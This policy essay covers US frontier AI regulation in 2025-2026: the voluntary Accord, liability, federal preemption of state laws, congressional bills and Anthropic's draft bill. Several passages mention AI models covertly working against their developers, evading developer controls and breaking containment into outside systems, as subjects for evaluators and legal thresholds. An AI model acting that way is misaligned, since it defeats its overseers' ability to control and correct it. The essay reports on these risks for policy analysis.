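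Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord states no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures.

The Accord may still have some legal force. The signers wrote that they were committed to its steps whether or not a law required them. If a company told customers it had met the Accord's terms when it hadn't, a state prosecutor could treat that as a deceptive statement, as California does with OpenAI's assurances about constant oversight. A prosecutor could easily prove that a company had hired no auditor by December 31, but would struggle to prove that its controls weren't "robust".

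### Whether existing law is enough

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing security laws would punish companies for neglecting these problems. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Sacks has a point, because prosecutors have used old laws against OpenAI, and they can ask for more than money. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that, besides California's suit, eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. But these cases also support the advocates, since the states could cite real break-ins.

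Liability is weakest for the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it weighs only its own costs, it won't spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though the expected damage is five times as large.

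Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that the country needs regulation as well as strong liability, and that the race between developers has to change. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more positive. He thought the Accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies also need in order to improve safety.

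### What the signers have done

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such attempts. They can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and talk to researchers.

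Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms settle part of October's dispute over what evaluators may publish, but OpenAI could still slow an investigation by declining to confirm what its staff say.

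Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI cited the Accord as its standard instead of that pledge, which is harder to meet.

The December dates make the Accord easier to check, much as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether all six companies have announced an auditor, but it will be harder to learn whether the auditors found anything or whether the boards acted on the findings.

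Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on October 4, or by about February 1.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has been trying to remove the binding state laws while asking companies for voluntary promises. Congress can preempt state laws, which means displacing them with federal law on the same matter. It has tried to do this for AI twice. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one attempt in the summer of 2025, and supporters later withdrew another from the annual defense bill, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

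On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, saying developers needed "a central source of approval" and couldn't go to 50 states for permission. The order works indirectly because a president can't cancel a state law by order. It directs the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. It also makes some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI rules. Finally, it calls for a proposed federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

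The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026, but several other steps, including the Commerce Department's list, had stalled by June, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The government had more success in Colorado. In April, xAI sued to block the state's AI law, which put duties on businesses that use AI for important decisions, and the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later, Colorado replaced the law with a much weaker one. In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law overrode the law Colorado had already replaced.

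The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. States might still fear a suit, since Colorado's legislature backed down before any court had decided the case there.

The best argument for one national rule is that a frontier model is trained once and then used everywhere. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a Substack essay by lockestep1776, accepts that Utah should regulate the sale of a chatbot to a teenager in Salt Lake City, but argues that because a company in California must meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, New York's legislators effectively set the deadline for California too. *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a Fox News commentary, adds that only the federal government has the classified systems and expertise to test for the most serious risks before release.

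Sacks cites about 1,200 state bills as evidence of "50 states going in 50 different directions", but most state bills never become law. Commonplace reports that states enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

The states mainly object that the federal government wants to remove their laws before it has a replacement. In a four-page framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones", but proposed no transparency duties for frontier developers. Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, calls the proposal largely an attempt to kill the laws in California and New York without replacing them.

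Opposition to preemption is bipartisan. Thirty-six state attorneys general, including those of Idaho and Mississippi, publicly opposed it in November 2025. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading proposal.

For frontier models, the complaint about a patchwork looks weak so far, because a company can obey all three state laws at once. It would be stronger if California adopted Newsom's plan for state safety standards and another state adopted different ones. A federal minimum that states could exceed would address the states' objection, but developers would still face different state rules above that minimum.

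### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to regulate frontier models. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie found that none of the bipartisan proposals had become law. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

In one of the strictest bills, from 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit every model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would give the government direct access to models,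 which California's law does not.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, started from the state laws instead. In June 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's provisions on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations. The 203 state legislators opposed this draft.

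Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal plan for frontier safety yet, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption.

In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would turn much of what California and New York require into federal duties, give the government emergency power to shut down a dangerous model, and permanently preempt the states. An under secretary of commerce would enforce it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that if this official didn't want to enforce the law, neither the states nor anyone else could.

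Senate Majority Leader John Thune drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The bill was still a draft in October.

### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic has written a competing bill. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing congressional offices a draft based on those ideas.

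Anthropic's June proposal would apply to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending threshold would cover a well-funded lab with no product yet, which California's revenue threshold does not. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

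Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Because the 72 hours would begin only when the assessment ended, a danger that evaluators noticed in the first week could go unreported until then.

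The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other agency could suspend a model.

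This threshold specifies the size of the harm but apparently not its probability. Suppose an evaluator finds a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 5,000 people this month. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the threshold, but a judge might still decide that such an unlikely harm isn't imminent. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud don't count.

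The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Companies write safety frameworks, and officials have strong powers to add rules | Companies write safety plans, and officials have almost no power to add rules |
| Who can stop a model | The government, under an emergency shutdown power | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
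| What happens to state law | Permanent preemption of state frontier rules | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Status | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Shared privately with congressional offices, and under revision in October |

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock, who gave Anthropic credit for "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". He thought its auditing provisions were better than the FRONTIER Act's, since auditors would work continuously and have firmer rights to information. But he thought the draft was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and that new bills should go further after the summer's attacks. Another commentator, Ketan Ramakrishnan, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

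Bullock also offered a reason other than greed for the weaker powers, which is that a president who disliked one AI company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Anthropic has cause to worry because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to switch off two models in June. A judge would have made the government present its evidence before the June shutdown. But the draft would leave export controls in place, so the government could still repeat the shutdown.

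Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics publicly. He said the company had taken the threshold from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended the court's role but said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He also said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

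Cimino pointed out that the draft covers models used only inside a company and requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. By his account, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the attack did so little damage that the government might not have been able to stop the tests afterward.

Mowshowitz wanted officials to be able to halt a model first and argue in court later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. This power would let officials act faster, but a mistaken order could force a company to withdraw its main product before it got a hearing. Mowshowitz also noted that the government would depend heavily on an evaluator chosen by the company.

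### Rules written by the companies they bind

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Critics accuse Anthropic of this for opposite reasons. The conservative site Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), argues that Amodei wants to put the whole industry under evaluators connected to Anthropic through funding, friendship and marriage. Mowshowitz thinks the October draft was too lenient and protected Anthropic from enforcement.

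Hot Air points to a real conflict of interest. The field has few qualified evaluators, many of them know people at the companies, and a law that requires evaluation gives them business. But the same conflict would arise under any audit law, and it is a reason for strict rules on independence or for having officials assign the evaluators. The draft's thresholds also exempt smaller competitors, so the law would do little to keep start-ups out of the market.

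The text supports Mowshowitz's version. The FRONTIER Act already had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor when Anthropic proposed weaker rulemaking and shutdown powers. OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules raises a similar suspicion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal covered preemption in far more detail than how to measure a model's risks, where to set thresholds, or who would carry out the assessments. Replacing the state laws would benefit all large developers, but it would benefit the public only if the federal rules worked.

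The companies can reply that bills rarely pass without their support. California's SB 1047 failed when industry opposed it, while Illinois's audit law passed easily with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cimino argued similarly about preemption, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit further regulation.

Illinois shows that companies will sometimes accept a new duty that outsiders can check, though they kept the right to write their own frameworks and choose their auditors. I think a company's support for a bill is therefore evidence that it can pass, but very weak evidence of whether it will work. Advocates can judge that better by looking at which enforcement powers the bill lost during negotiations.

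On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on pacing that went well beyond the October draft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law.

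The essay sets out five principles. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Officials could block the model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also proposes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The essay commits Anthropic to much less than a bill would, but if the company revises its draft bill to match the essay, the charge that it is protecting itself from enforcement will be harder to sustain.

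### Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Anthropic spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. It also lobbies on issues other than safety, and has spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting policies in California that favor data centers.

Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections, then withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes. That still left $40 million. Jay Shooster, also quoted by Mowshowitz, took the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were spending far less than they had advertised and that groups that favor safety rules were stronger than Washington had expected. Meta may have had other reasons, and the withdrawal doesn't show which side spent more or whether the money changed any votes.

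In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on September 22, three-quarters of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. People who hold that view may still disagree about preemption, audits or who should be able to shut down a model. The poll also came out two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when AI was prominent in the news.

The writer Jasmine Sun argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the Hugging Face attack had united AI safety advocates with people who disliked AI companies because of their data centers. The two movements used to distrust each other, and the data center opponents had long seen safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies. If the alliance lasts, members of Congress will hear about frontier AI from many more voters than the safety groups could reach alone, though many of those voters may care more about a nearby data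 center than about who audits OpenAI.
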